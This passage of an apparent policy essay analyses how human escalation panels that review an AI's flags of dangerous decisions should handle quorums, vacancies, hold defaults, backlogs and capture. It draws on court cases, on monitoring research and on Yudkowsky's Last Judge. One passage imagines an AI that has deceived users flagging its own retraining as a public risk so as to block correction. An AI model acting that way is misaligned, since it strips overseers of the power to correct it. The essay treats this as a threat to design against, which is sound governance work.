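The most promising combination of safeguards against capture by AI companies is probably the one closest to the Gujarat experiment. An outside body would draw reviewers from a broad pool and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, and other reviewers would recheck a sample of their work. No comparable experiment exists for heads of state, so the case for using divided appointments and long terms to prevent capture by them rests mainly on arithmetic and the experience of courts.

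### Who checks the panel?

The more of these protections a panel has, the harder it is for anybody to correct it. Nine anonymous people with eighteen-year terms, some of them foreign, could stop an elected president from acting, and voters could not remove them. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* made a similar objection to independent agencies. It argued that the public knows whom to blame and dismiss when one person is responsible, and that spreading power among many officials makes this less clear. The majority added that agencies free of the president tend to become more subservient to Congress. A panel that no president can influence might likewise serve the opposition, or a rival AI company whose former employees fill the pool, and uphold false flags on its behalf.

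This objection is strong when voters can reverse the decision later. If a panel wrongly stops a president from reorganising a ministry, it has overruled the electorate for little benefit. The objection is much weaker when nobody can undo the decision. After the drone order, for instance, a president who alone commands the security forces may never have to face the voters again. A panel should therefore have strong protection only if its powers are narrow. It could be allowed to block a few listed kinds of decision but not to order anything itself, and be required to publish its reasons.

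Even a panel with narrow powers can be wrong, so somebody other than the principal should be able to overrule it or remove its members. A court could dismiss a member for proven misconduct. Two-thirds of the legislature could release a blocked decision in a public vote, which would make elected politicians responsible for the result. But a president whose party held two-thirds of the seats could use such a vote to get around the panel. Requiring a second vote after the next election would prevent this for decisions that can wait until then, but not for urgent ones, such as those about a vaccine or a military emergency.

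## What if the panel cannot meet or cannot decide in time?

A president who lacks the votes to overrule a panel may find it easier to stop it from ruling. He can leave seats empty, dismiss a few members, or submit an order the night before it has to take effect.

### Quorums and empty seats

A quorum prevents a few members from ruling for the whole panel. Without one, if a president dismissed the six members of a nine-member panel who opposed his drone order, the remaining three could release it 3–0. A quorum of seven would make that ruling invalid, but three empty seats, for whatever reason, would also stop the panel from ruling.

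Members can exploit a quorum by staying away. If q of n members must take part, n − q + 1 absentees can stop the panel from ruling, so three absentees can stop a nine-member panel with a quorum of seven. Suppose that panel needs six votes to block a decision, and the hold on the decision lapses if there is no ruling. It takes four members to defeat a block by voting, but three can get the decision released by staying away. Setting the quorum no higher than the number of votes needed to block removes this advantage.

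Empty seats also affect the vote, depending on how the rules define the threshold. A threshold of six out of nine can mean six votes regardless of how many members are sitting, or two-thirds of the members present. Both rules require six votes when all nine seats are filled. When only six are filled, the first requires unanimity, so any member can veto a block, while the second requires four votes. The table uses the same reviewers as the earlier threshold examples, who independently vote to block 80% of dangerous decisions and 30% of harmless ones.

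| Members sitting | Six votes always needed: dangerous blocked | Six votes always needed: harmless blocked | Two-thirds of those present: votes needed | Two-thirds of those present: dangerous blocked | Two-thirds of those present: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91% | 2.5% | 6 | 91% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 6 | 80% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 58% | 0.4% | 5 | 85% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 26% | 0.07% | 4 | 90% | 7% |
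| 5 | 0% | 0% | 4 | 74% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 90% | 22% |

If six votes are needed regardless of how many members are present, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote for release, so a principal can benefit from vacancies without persuading anybody. If the rule instead requires two-thirds of the members present, a panel of three still catches most dangerous decisions, but it blocks more than eight times as many harmless ones as the full panel and is much easier to capture. Combining the two-thirds rule with a quorum of six would let the panel work with up to three vacancies but prevent three members from deciding on their own.

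### South Korea's Constitutional Court

South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine justices. The president appoints all of them, but the National Assembly selects three and the chief justice of the Supreme Court nominates another three. The law requires at least seven justices to hear a case, and the constitution requires six votes to remove a president.

In October 2024 three justices' terms were about to end, and the Assembly had not chosen successors. The Assembly had impeached Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, in August, and she was suspended from office until the court ruled. The six remaining justices would be too few to hear her case, so she asked the court to suspend the quorum rule. It did so on 14 October, three days before the three justices left. Asiae's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook* (2024) reports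 that the court did this because Lee would otherwise have stayed suspended indefinitely without a hearing, and the law provided no substitute justices. The court also distinguished the quorum for hearing a case from the votes needed to decide it, since the remaining justices could gather evidence at once and wait for new colleagues before ruling.

Seven weeks later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. Six justices could now hear the case, but removing him would take all six votes, so any one justice could have returned him to office. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the justices disagreed about whether such a small bench should rule.

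*Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* (Won, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed over the court's empty seats. Acting president Han Duck-soo refused to appoint the three justices the Assembly had selected unless the parties agreed on them, and the Assembly impeached him too. His successor, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two but withheld the third, even after the court ruled unanimously that this refusal violated the Assembly's authority. On 4 April 2025, 111 days after Yoon's impeachment, the eight justices voted unanimously to remove him.

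All eight voted to remove him, so the original six would presumably have been enough, but nobody could have known that in December. Won points out that the country's three highest officials could shape the court's membership while they were subject to its rulings.

Two more justices retired that April, which left seven, exactly the number needed to hear cases. The court had just suspended Han's choice of replacements, one of whom was under police investigation and a lifelong friend of Yoon. The court is now working again. The Korea Herald reported that in October 2026 the court partially suspended the ruling party's decision to exclude an opposition lawmaker from a parliamentary audit.

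### The WTO's Appellate Body

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. It has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Appointments require consensus among the WTO's member governments, so one government can block them. The United States has blocked them for years, accusing the body of exceeding its powers. The last member's term ended in 2020.

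There is little sign of a settlement over the US blockade of WTO Appellate Body selection. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes the blockade as six years old. In October 2026, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* called the reform talks "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement".

The vacancies do more damage because, by default, a first-instance ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to a body with no members and keep the disputed trade measure in place. Some governments, including the European Union and China, have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead, but this agreement does not bind governments that have not joined it, such as the United States.

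### The US privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines how US counterterrorism and intelligence programmes affect Americans' rights. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025 the White House told two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and the president dismissed them. The chair was already due to leave, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

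LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that they were dismissed solely to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. A judge ordered them reinstated in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order on 1 July. The case was still before the court in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for the board's independence. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* has probably made their case harder to win.

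According to The Record, the board cannot open or close projects without a quorum, but its staff can continue work the board had already approved. They still publish reports under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes one such report, which largely praised Section 702, the foreign surveillance programme, and warned that too few FBI searches for Americans' information could lead the government to miss threats. A critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials, PCLOB.

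The staff still criticise the government. In another report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity. But nobody can tell what a full board would have concluded about Section 702, and readers may mistake a staff report for the judgment of five members from both parties.

### Keeping enough members in place

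A legislature can also disable a court by raising its quorum. Seven of the fifteen seats on Taiwan's Constitutional Court fell vacant at the end of October 2024, and two rounds of nominations filled none of them, as Justice Tsai Tsai-chen (2025) wrote in a separate opinion. In December 2024, the legislature passed a law requiring at least ten justices to take part in a judgment, when only eight were left. Taiwan's Constitutional Court (2025) struck the law down a year later, citing serious flaws in how the legislature had passed it and a breach of the separation of powers. By March 2026 the court was issuing decisions again, but with only five justices, a third of a full bench.

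In both Korea and Taiwan, justices decided the fate of their own quorum rule. An escalation panel could be given the same power, but three loyal members could then use it to authorise themselves to rule. It would be safer for the founding rules to say how to fill gaps:

- Members stay until their successors arrive. The privacy board's law already allows this for up to a year, which helps against slow appointments but not against dismissals.
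- Substitutes, chosen in advance, take vacant seats in a fixed order, so that nobody can pick a convenient one.
- If a seat stays empty for thirty days, a lottery fills it from the pool of qualified people.

### Three defaults

These rules can fail too, so the designer must still choose what happens to a flagged decision when no ruling comes.

| Default | What a disabled panel amounts to | Who gains by delay | Error that follows |
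|---|---|---|---|
| The hold lapses and the decision proceeds | A warning with a delay | The principal | Misses |
| The hold stands until a ruling | An AI veto | Anyone who wants the decision stopped | Mistaken overrides |
| The hold lasts a fixed time, and a smaller duty panel can renew it | Review by the duty panel | Whichever side the duty panel favours | Some of both |

In the opening example, a working panel produced about 11 misses and 100 mistaken overrides. Suppose it could not meet for a tenth of the year. Misses would rise to about 20 if holds lapsed, and mistaken overrides would rise to about 190 if holds stood, although some of the blocked decisions could go ahead once the panel returned. These figures assume the panel fails at random times. A president who can choose when it fails will choose the week of his drone order, so a lapsing hold will give no protection against it.

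A standing hold removes that incentive but gives anyone who wants to paralyse a government a reason to disable the panel. While the panel cannot rule, every flagged decision stays blocked, including those the AI flagged wrongly, and in the opening example nine flags in ten were false.

Korean impeachment works much like a flag with a standing hold, because the accused official is suspended until the court rules. Before the 2024 vacancies, Korea JoongAng Daily's *In South Korea, concern grows over weaponized constitutional court* warned that with six justices or fewer, hearings would stop and the suspension would drag on. Even with enough justices, Han spent 87 days out of office over an impeachment that seven of the eight rejected, according to Asiae's *Han Deok-su Impeachment 'Dismissed'*. *Ruling party outlines grounds to impeach chief justice* (Bahk, 2026) reported that the ruling party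 plans to seek a vote by the end of December 2026 on impeaching the Supreme Court's chief justice. If it passes, he could lose his powers for months even if the Constitutional Court eventually clears him.

Empty seats and delay do not always help the same person. Because seats were empty, one vote could save Yoon, but each week of delay kept him suspended for another week.

A renewable hold limits how long the AI can block anything on its own. Suppose a hold lasts two weeks and two votes from a duty panel of three can renew it. With the same reviewers as before, the duty panel would renew the hold on 90% of dangerous decisions and 22% of harmless ones. But if three new people voted each time, the principal would need only one failed renewal to go ahead with a dangerous decision. After six renewals, or about three months, only 52% of dangerous decisions would still be on hold. Keeping the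 same three members would prevent most of this decline, but it would give the principal more time to influence them.

For irreversible decisions that can wait, a renewable hold seems the best of the three. It still needs a rule for whether the hold lapses or continues if the duty panel cannot meet either.

### Decisions that cannot wait

How long a decision can wait depends on the subject, and the cost of a wrong release depends on whether anyone can reverse it.

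| Time available | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Disconnecting part of a power grid during a cyberattack: act now, review afterwards | Firing at what may be an incoming missile: follow rules approved in advance |
| Days | Temporarily closing a port: duty panel, and the hold lapses if it does not rule | Publishing a virus sequence during an outbreak: duty panel at once, full panel within days |
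| Months | Reorganising a ministry: full panel, and the hold lapses at a deadline | Releasing an engineered bacterium nationwide: full panel with investigators and a renewable hold |

A panel cannot work when a decision is needed within minutes, because finding the members and having them read even a two-page brief takes longer. It could still review the rules for such emergencies in advance, for example by deciding when a missile defence system may fire without further approval. That would check the rules but not how someone applies them during an emergency.

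If the decision can wait hours or days, members can be on call. Suppose each has a 60% chance of being available within an hour. A panel of nine would reach a quorum of seven only 23% of the time, and a quorum of five 73% of the time. Adding six substitutes would raise the chance of finding seven people to about 90%. These figures assume members' absences are independent, but a public holiday or an attack on the telephone network could make most of them unavailable at once.

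Sometimes the principal can take a reversible step while the panel considers the irreversible one. The laboratory director could give the virus sequence to a few vaccine makers under strict confidentiality while the panel takes another week to decide whether to publish it. The vaccine work would start at once, though a recipient might leak the sequence.

Review after the fact suits urgent decisions that somebody can stop or undo. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can start surveillance in an emergency without a judge's approval but must apply to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop. The same rule would not help with a published sequence, which nobody can withdraw. It would also fail for the drone order, since a president who alone commands the security forces might ignore the later ruling.

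Any exception for emergencies gives principals a reason to call any order urgent. Someone other than the principal should therefore certify the urgency, and the later review should check whether the emergency was real. A principal who has planned an order for six months should not be able to skip review by announcing it the night before.

### Too many flags

A panel with every seat filled can still fail because it has too many cases. If flags arrive at random and cases vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives

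average weeks from flag to ruling = 1 / (rulings the panel can make per week − flags per week)

A panel that can make four rulings a week takes half a week on average to rule on each flag when it receives two flags a week. At 3.6 flags a week, the average is two and a half weeks, and at 3.9 it is ten. Above four, the backlog keeps growing. If the 1,098 flags in the opening example arrived in one year, this panel would need more than five years to review them.

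Since March 2026, people have been able to ask South Korea's Constitutional Court to overturn other courts' rulings, and by mid-July it had received 1,463 petitions, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026). Panels of three justices screen them. A panel can dismiss a petition only if all three justices agree and a listed ground applies, and all other petitions go to the full bench, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). Only 13 petitions had reached the full bench by July.

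This would work less well for flags about catastrophes. Many of the Korean grounds are formal, such as a missed deadline or the lack of a lawyer, and three justices can check them quickly. A flag about a soil bacterium has no formal grounds that reviewers could check so quickly. If three of the reviewers from the earlier examples all had to agree to dismiss a flag, they would dismiss less than 1% of correct flags but only 34% of false ones. If two votes were enough, they would dismiss 78% of false flags but also 10% of correct ones.

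A principal could also deliberately flood the panel with dozens of alarming but harmless decisions in the same week as the drone order. If holds lapsed after two weeks, the order could take effect before anyone had read the file. Limiting the number of holds would not help, because the AI might use them all on decoys. The panel could instead take the most dangerous and least reversible cases first, and start the two-week clock only when it opens a file. A president who flooded the panel would then delay his own decisions. But an AI that raised too many flags would delay them too, so the panel would also need the power to dismiss similar flags as a group.

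## When is a panel better than a veto or a warning?

Unlike a veto or a warning, a panel needs members, substitutes, investigators and time, so it is worth having only if it leads to better decisions.

Suppose an AI flags 1,000 decisions as dangerous, but 900 of them are harmless. If the AI has a veto, it blocks all 1,000. A panel that released 80% of the harmless decisions and 10% of the dangerous ones would let through 720 harmless decisions and 10 dangerous ones. The panel is therefore better than the veto only if releasing a dangerous decision is less than 72 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

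In general, let f be the share of flags that are mistaken, c the chance that the panel releases a mistakenly flagged decision, and m the chance that it releases a correctly flagged one. Ignoring delay, the panel beats the veto if

f × c × cost of a mistaken override > (1 − f) × m × cost of a miss

The two arrangements are equally good when the cost of a miss, divided by the cost of a mistaken override, equals

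break-even ratio = f / (1 − f) × c / m

Here the odds that a flag is mistaken, f / (1 − f), are 9. The panel is eight times as likely to release a harmless decision as a dangerous one, so c / m is 8, and the break-even ratio is 72.

### Panel against warning

If the AI can only warn, the result depends on the principal. The table compares three invented principals with the veto and the panel. For a warning, a mistaken override means that the principal abandons a harmless decision.

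| Arrangement | Mistaken overrides | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI veto | 900 | 0 |
| Panel | 180 | 10 |
| Warning to a careless principal | 45 | 60 |
| Warning to a determined principal | 0 | 100 |
| Warning to a careful principal | 90 | 10 |

The careless principal goes ahead with 95% of the harmless decisions and 60% of the dangerous ones. A panel would prevent 50 of her misses and add 135 mistaken overrides, so it is better than a warning if a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a mistaken override. For her decisions, the panel is the best of the three arrangements when this ratio is between 2.7 and 72. The determined principal ignores every warning, as the president with the drone order would, so the panel is better than a warning at any ratio above 2.

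The careful principal makes half as many mistaken overrides as the panel and has the same number of misses. She might be a laboratory director who knows her lab's virus better than nine outsiders do and would lose her career if it caused an outbreak. A designer should therefore ask whether the principal wants to avoid the harm and whether she knows more than the reviewers would.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that giving a warning doesn't excuse a powerful system for then carrying out a dangerous order. He imagined a hunter-gatherer, Fred, whose genie explains that his wish is dangerous. Fred orders the genie to stop arguing, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. Fred endangers mainly himself, but a minister who ignores a warning about a soil bacterium endangers people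 who never heard the warning.

### When the feared harm is human extinction

On the figures above, the AI should have a veto. The panel is better only if the average mistaken override is at least as bad as about 110 million deaths, a 72nd of the about eight billion that extinction would cause. Losing a harvest or delaying a paper is nowhere near as bad, and counting the future generations who would never be born widens the gap.

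But extinction flags are probably mistaken far more than 90% of the time. If one in 10,000 is right, the break-even ratio rises to about 80,000, and the panel is better if the average mistaken override is as bad as 100,000 deaths. As with other catastrophes, nobody can measure the share of flags that are right from past cases, and nobody would survive a missed extinction threat to record it.

A designer can also make the panel more cautious. The next table uses the nine reviewers from the earlier threshold examples, who each vote to block 80% of dangerous decisions and 30% of harmless ones. Nine in ten flags are mistaken throughout the table. In the last column, each reviewer copies a common source half the time.

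| Votes needed to block | Break-even ratio: independent errors | Break-even ratio: shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 414 | 46 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 117 |
| 1 | 709,000 | 724 |

If one vote can block a decision and the reviewers are independent, the panel beats the veto whenever the average mistaken override is as bad as about 11,000 deaths. If the reviewers share errors, the figure is 11 million. Independence therefore matters most for the worst harms. But the one-vote rule also makes the panel less useful, because nine independent reviewers would unanimously release only 4% of the harmless decisions.

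### A block that stops a defence

As in the virus case, a mistaken override can be as bad as a miss if it delays a vaccine or some other defence. With a break-even ratio of 72, the panel beats the veto if more than one mistaken flag in 72 would stop the only defence against an equally bad catastrophe. This holds even for extinction, because the same harm is on both sides of the comparison.

It is hard to say whether one in 72 is realistic. Defensive work often looks dangerous, since vaccine makers grow viruses and security teams attack their own networks, so an AI may flag it often. But most defences have alternatives. If one mistaken flag in ten concerns a defence, and one in ten of those defences has no alternative, then only one mistaken flag in 100 concerns an indispensable defence. That is below one in 72, so the veto is still better. Principals would also learn to describe weapons as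 defences, so a panel would have to check whether the threat was real.

### Reviewers who nearly always agree with the AI

Suppose the panel adopts the AI's verdict without thinking in 95% of cases and judges as before in the rest. Then c, the share of harmless flagged decisions it releases, falls from 80% to 4%, and m, the share of dangerous ones it releases, falls from 10% to 0.5%. The break-even ratio is still 72, because both have fallen by the same factor. But the panel now works almost like a veto, since out of 1,000 flags it releases only 36 of the 900 harmless decisions and an average of 0.5 of the 100 dangerous ones.

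The panel still costs as much as before, though. If preventing one mistaken override is worth the cost of 20 reviews, 1,000 reviews must prevent at least 50 to be worthwhile. This panel prevents only 36, so it is worse than a veto even if the extra misses don't matter. The original panel would have prevented 720. The experiments on deference don't show which of these two panels real reviewers would resemble.

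### Can people judge a far more capable system?

As AI systems improve, reviewers may understand less and less of the reasoning behind a flag. If nine people judge a system far more capable than they are, they can accept its verdict as a formality, or they can introduce errors by rejecting it for reasons worse than the system's own.

The formula supports this objection in two ways. First, if reviewers cannot tell correct flags from mistaken ones, c equals m, and the break-even ratio falls from 72 to 9. Even below 9, ignoring every flag is better than using such a panel, so the panel is never the best choice. Second, a more capable AI should raise fewer mistaken flags. If one flag in ten were mistaken, the original panel would beat the veto only if a mistaken override were worse than a catastrophe.

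Adding reviewers might not help. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish reviewers who miss a failure because people are fallible from reviewers who don't understand enough to find that kind of failure at all. Further review can reduce errors caused by fallibility, but it can't make up for reviewers' lack of understanding. They conclude that meaningful supervision is sometimes impossible.

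Checking AI systems also seems to be getting harder. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help monitors catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening. A monitor is typically another AI that reads the system's actions and written reasoning. Reviewers on a panel may rely on the same written reasoning.

But the same evidence is a reason not to give the AI a veto. The institute says developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. It has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Greater capability makes flags more accurate only if the AI is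 trying to flag real dangers. Suppose a company decides to retrain its AI because it has been deceiving users, and the AI flags the retraining as a grave risk to the public. With a veto, the AI could stop the company from correcting it. Nine reviewers might not follow the AI's technical argument, but they could see that it stands to gain from blocking the retraining.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

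People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding the two large primes whose product is a given 300-digit number may take years, but a computer can multiply them in an instant. Reviewers could likewise check a flag if it includes a specific mechanism. For example, if the proposed mechanism is that one gene lets the wheat bacterium survive in wild grassland, a laboratory can delete the gene and see whether the bacterium dies. Manheim and Homewood give a similar example from software, where people can't meaningfully follow an AI's changes to a complex program as it makes them, but can test the result or sometimes prove that it meets a formal guarantee.

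Testing during a hold helps more when the flag is correct than when it is mistaken. One successful experiment can confirm a danger, but refuting one mechanism doesn't show that a flagged bacterium is safe. Some dangers also can't be checked in time. If the AI predicts that the bacterium will exchange genes with a soil species within twenty years, no experiment during a hold will settle whether it is right. If a panel releases every decision whose danger it can neither confirm nor refute, it will release some dangerous ones, and if it blocks them all, it will be close to a veto.

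### Disagreements about values

Someone has to choose how many mistaken overrides are worth accepting to avoid one miss, because better forecasts alone can't determine that. If nine in ten of an AI's flags are mistaken, letting it block decisions makes sense only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a mistaken override.

A legislature could choose the ratio in advance and leave the AI to apply it, so the argument from values supports human control over the standard more strongly than it supports a panel for every case. A panel is most useful when nobody foresaw the conflict. For example, the bacterium might save the harvest but wipe out a mushroom that a few mountain villages depend on, and a law about engineered organisms probably wouldn't address that conflict.

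### A right to decide badly

People may also be entitled to make some decisions even if an AI would make them better. A patient may refuse an operation even when her surgeon is right that it would save her life. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought that if someone has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should leave it there, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering "for their own good". He thought genies needed different precautions.

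The patient has a right to decide about her own body, but a minister who releases a bacterium is taking risks with other people's lives. Nine reviewers don't have the patient's kind of right either, so they need authority from the people at risk. They might get it from an elected legislature that creates the panel, or from being chosen in a lottery open to the public. Nine specialists hired by a company may judge more accurately, but they have a weaker claim to decide for everyone else.

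One way to weigh this entitlement is to count every block that no human approved as a wrong in itself, as bad as a mistaken override, whether or not the AI was right. The veto then produces 1,000 such wrongs in addition to its 900 mistaken overrides, and the break-even ratio rises from 72 to 172. That increase might change the outcome of a dispute about a ministry's budget, but it makes little difference when the feared harm is extinction.

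Even if self-government is a right that can't be traded for other benefits, it is hard to see how that right could include risking everyone's death without their consent, especially since those deaths would also end everyone else's self-government.

### Yudkowsky's Last Judge

In the same 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considered a human check on a system no panel could hope to understand. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. Before irrevocably starting the system, the programmers could appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions a related "preview"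 function, in which an AI describes what it will do before doing it.

Yudkowsky thought the judge could prevent a disaster but should have no power to improve the plan. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He argued that programmers who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world, whereas stopping the AI would leave humanity no worse off.

The Last Judge can block what the AI would do, while an escalation panel can release what the AI would block. Adding a Last Judge therefore can't cause a miss unless people rely on the judge and become careless elsewhere. An escalation panel can cause one just by releasing something it shouldn't. Yudkowsky also wanted a veto over the programmers, and advised them never to act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto". He meant a system the programmers had already verified, and nobody has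 such a system today.

Yudkowsky was unsure whether a Last Judge would be necessary and thought one would be difficult to set up safely, partly because even a good future would shock the judge. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have pressed the off switch over that. His example for a modern judge involves grieving parents and a learned philosophical justification for what has happened to their infants. He didn't expect to answer ten such questions correctly himself. So a dispute about values can be as hard for a reviewer to judge as a technical one, at least when the change is large enough.

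A judge who can only veto can still steer the outcome by vetoing repeatedly. Yudkowsky would have allowed the programmers at least three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, which would be four bits. Likewise, if the agriculture minister redrafts her plan until the panel accepts it, and the panel rejects three drafts out of four, the reviewers are helping to write agricultural policy even though they only vote yes or no.

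### Who should have the final say?

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of the compact's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

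The principle of human control seems to rule out a permanent AI veto, but it doesn't settle the choice between a warning and a panel, because it doesn't specify which humans should have control. If drones obey the president alone, a human still controls them. A panel that stops him also keeps humans in control, and it fits better with Burnham's emphasis on governments that serve the public.

Supporters of binding AI restraints reply that people often bind themselves in advance because they don't trust their later judgment. A legislature that could repeal a veto it had written into law would still have the final say over the rules, though not over each case. An AI also can't be bribed or frightened as nine reviewers can, and it can respond in seconds. If powerful technology eventually lets small groups cause enormous harm, human reviewers may be too slow and too few to stop them.

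A president who can't intimidate an AI may still be able to have it altered, which weakens this argument. An AI that can stop a president by force could also do great harm if its judgment were wrong. A more modest veto would only let the AI refuse to help. The AI could decline to draft the drone order, for instance, but couldn't stop the president's staff from writing it. That is much safer, but it protects people only while the principal has no other way to get the work done.

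Binding restraints are easiest to defend where people can state the limit precisely. Manheim and Homewood mention medical pumps with set dose ranges and industrial robots in safety cages. They argue that automatic control can be sufficient without human oversight only if its designers have formally specified every relevant system and scenario. A machine that makes DNA could similarly be programmed to block production of the smallpox genome. "May cause grave harm" is much too vague for a binding restraint because the AI must interpret it afresh in each case. A panel is most useful for these judgments. A legislature could use both methods by giving the AI a veto over a short, published list of acts and sending all other flags of possible grave harm to a panel.

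### False legitimacy

A captured panel approves whatever the principal wants, so the action goes ahead just as it would if he ignored a warning. But if the president overrides a warning about his drone order, everyone can see that he is responsible. If a captured panel approves the order, he can say that nine independent experts found it safe, and officers who might have refused to carry it out may decide that the question is settled.

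Suppose that officers, courts and journalists together stop a dangerous order 30% of the time after an ignored warning, but only 10% of the time after a panel has cleared it. An honest panel blocks 90% of dangerous orders itself, so 91% are stopped in all. If the panel is captured, only 10% are stopped. With these invented figures, the panel beats the warning as long as its chance of capture is below about 75%. False legitimacy is therefore a good reason to reject a panel whose members the president names, since he had a loyal majority 98% of the time in the earlier example, but it is not a reason to reject panels in general.

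A deferential panel makes the AI's decisions look like human ones. If the reviewers approve nearly every flag without thinking, the agriculture minister can't easily complain that a machine overruled her. Developers might cite the panel's agreement as evidence that the AI is accurate and as a reason to give it more power. Manheim and Homewood write that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision provides "a veneer of human oversight" over an automated process.

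Trust in a safeguard can also make people take risks they would otherwise avoid. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* discusses an off switch controlled by an AI's model of a wiser human being. The switch might fail, and a team might launch a dangerous system only because they trusted the switch. The essay compares this to a driver who would be safer without a seatbelt because he thinks it protects against every effect of a crash. Sensible people might also disable a switch that kept stopping their project, especially if they feared a rival would launch something worse. A company racing its competitors could do the same to a panel that kept blocking its products.

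Manheim and Homewood would put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the AI. Developers should identify the risks that human supervision addresses, explain how it could fail, and submit these claims to public or outside review. Otherwise, they argue, nobody can distinguish the supervision from "performative safety-washing". For an escalation panel, the operator could publish who appoints and pays the reviewers, and how often they release harmless test cases and dangerous ones. If the reviewers uphold the flags on harmless cases about as often as on dangerous ones, the operator should stop presenting their votes as an independent check.
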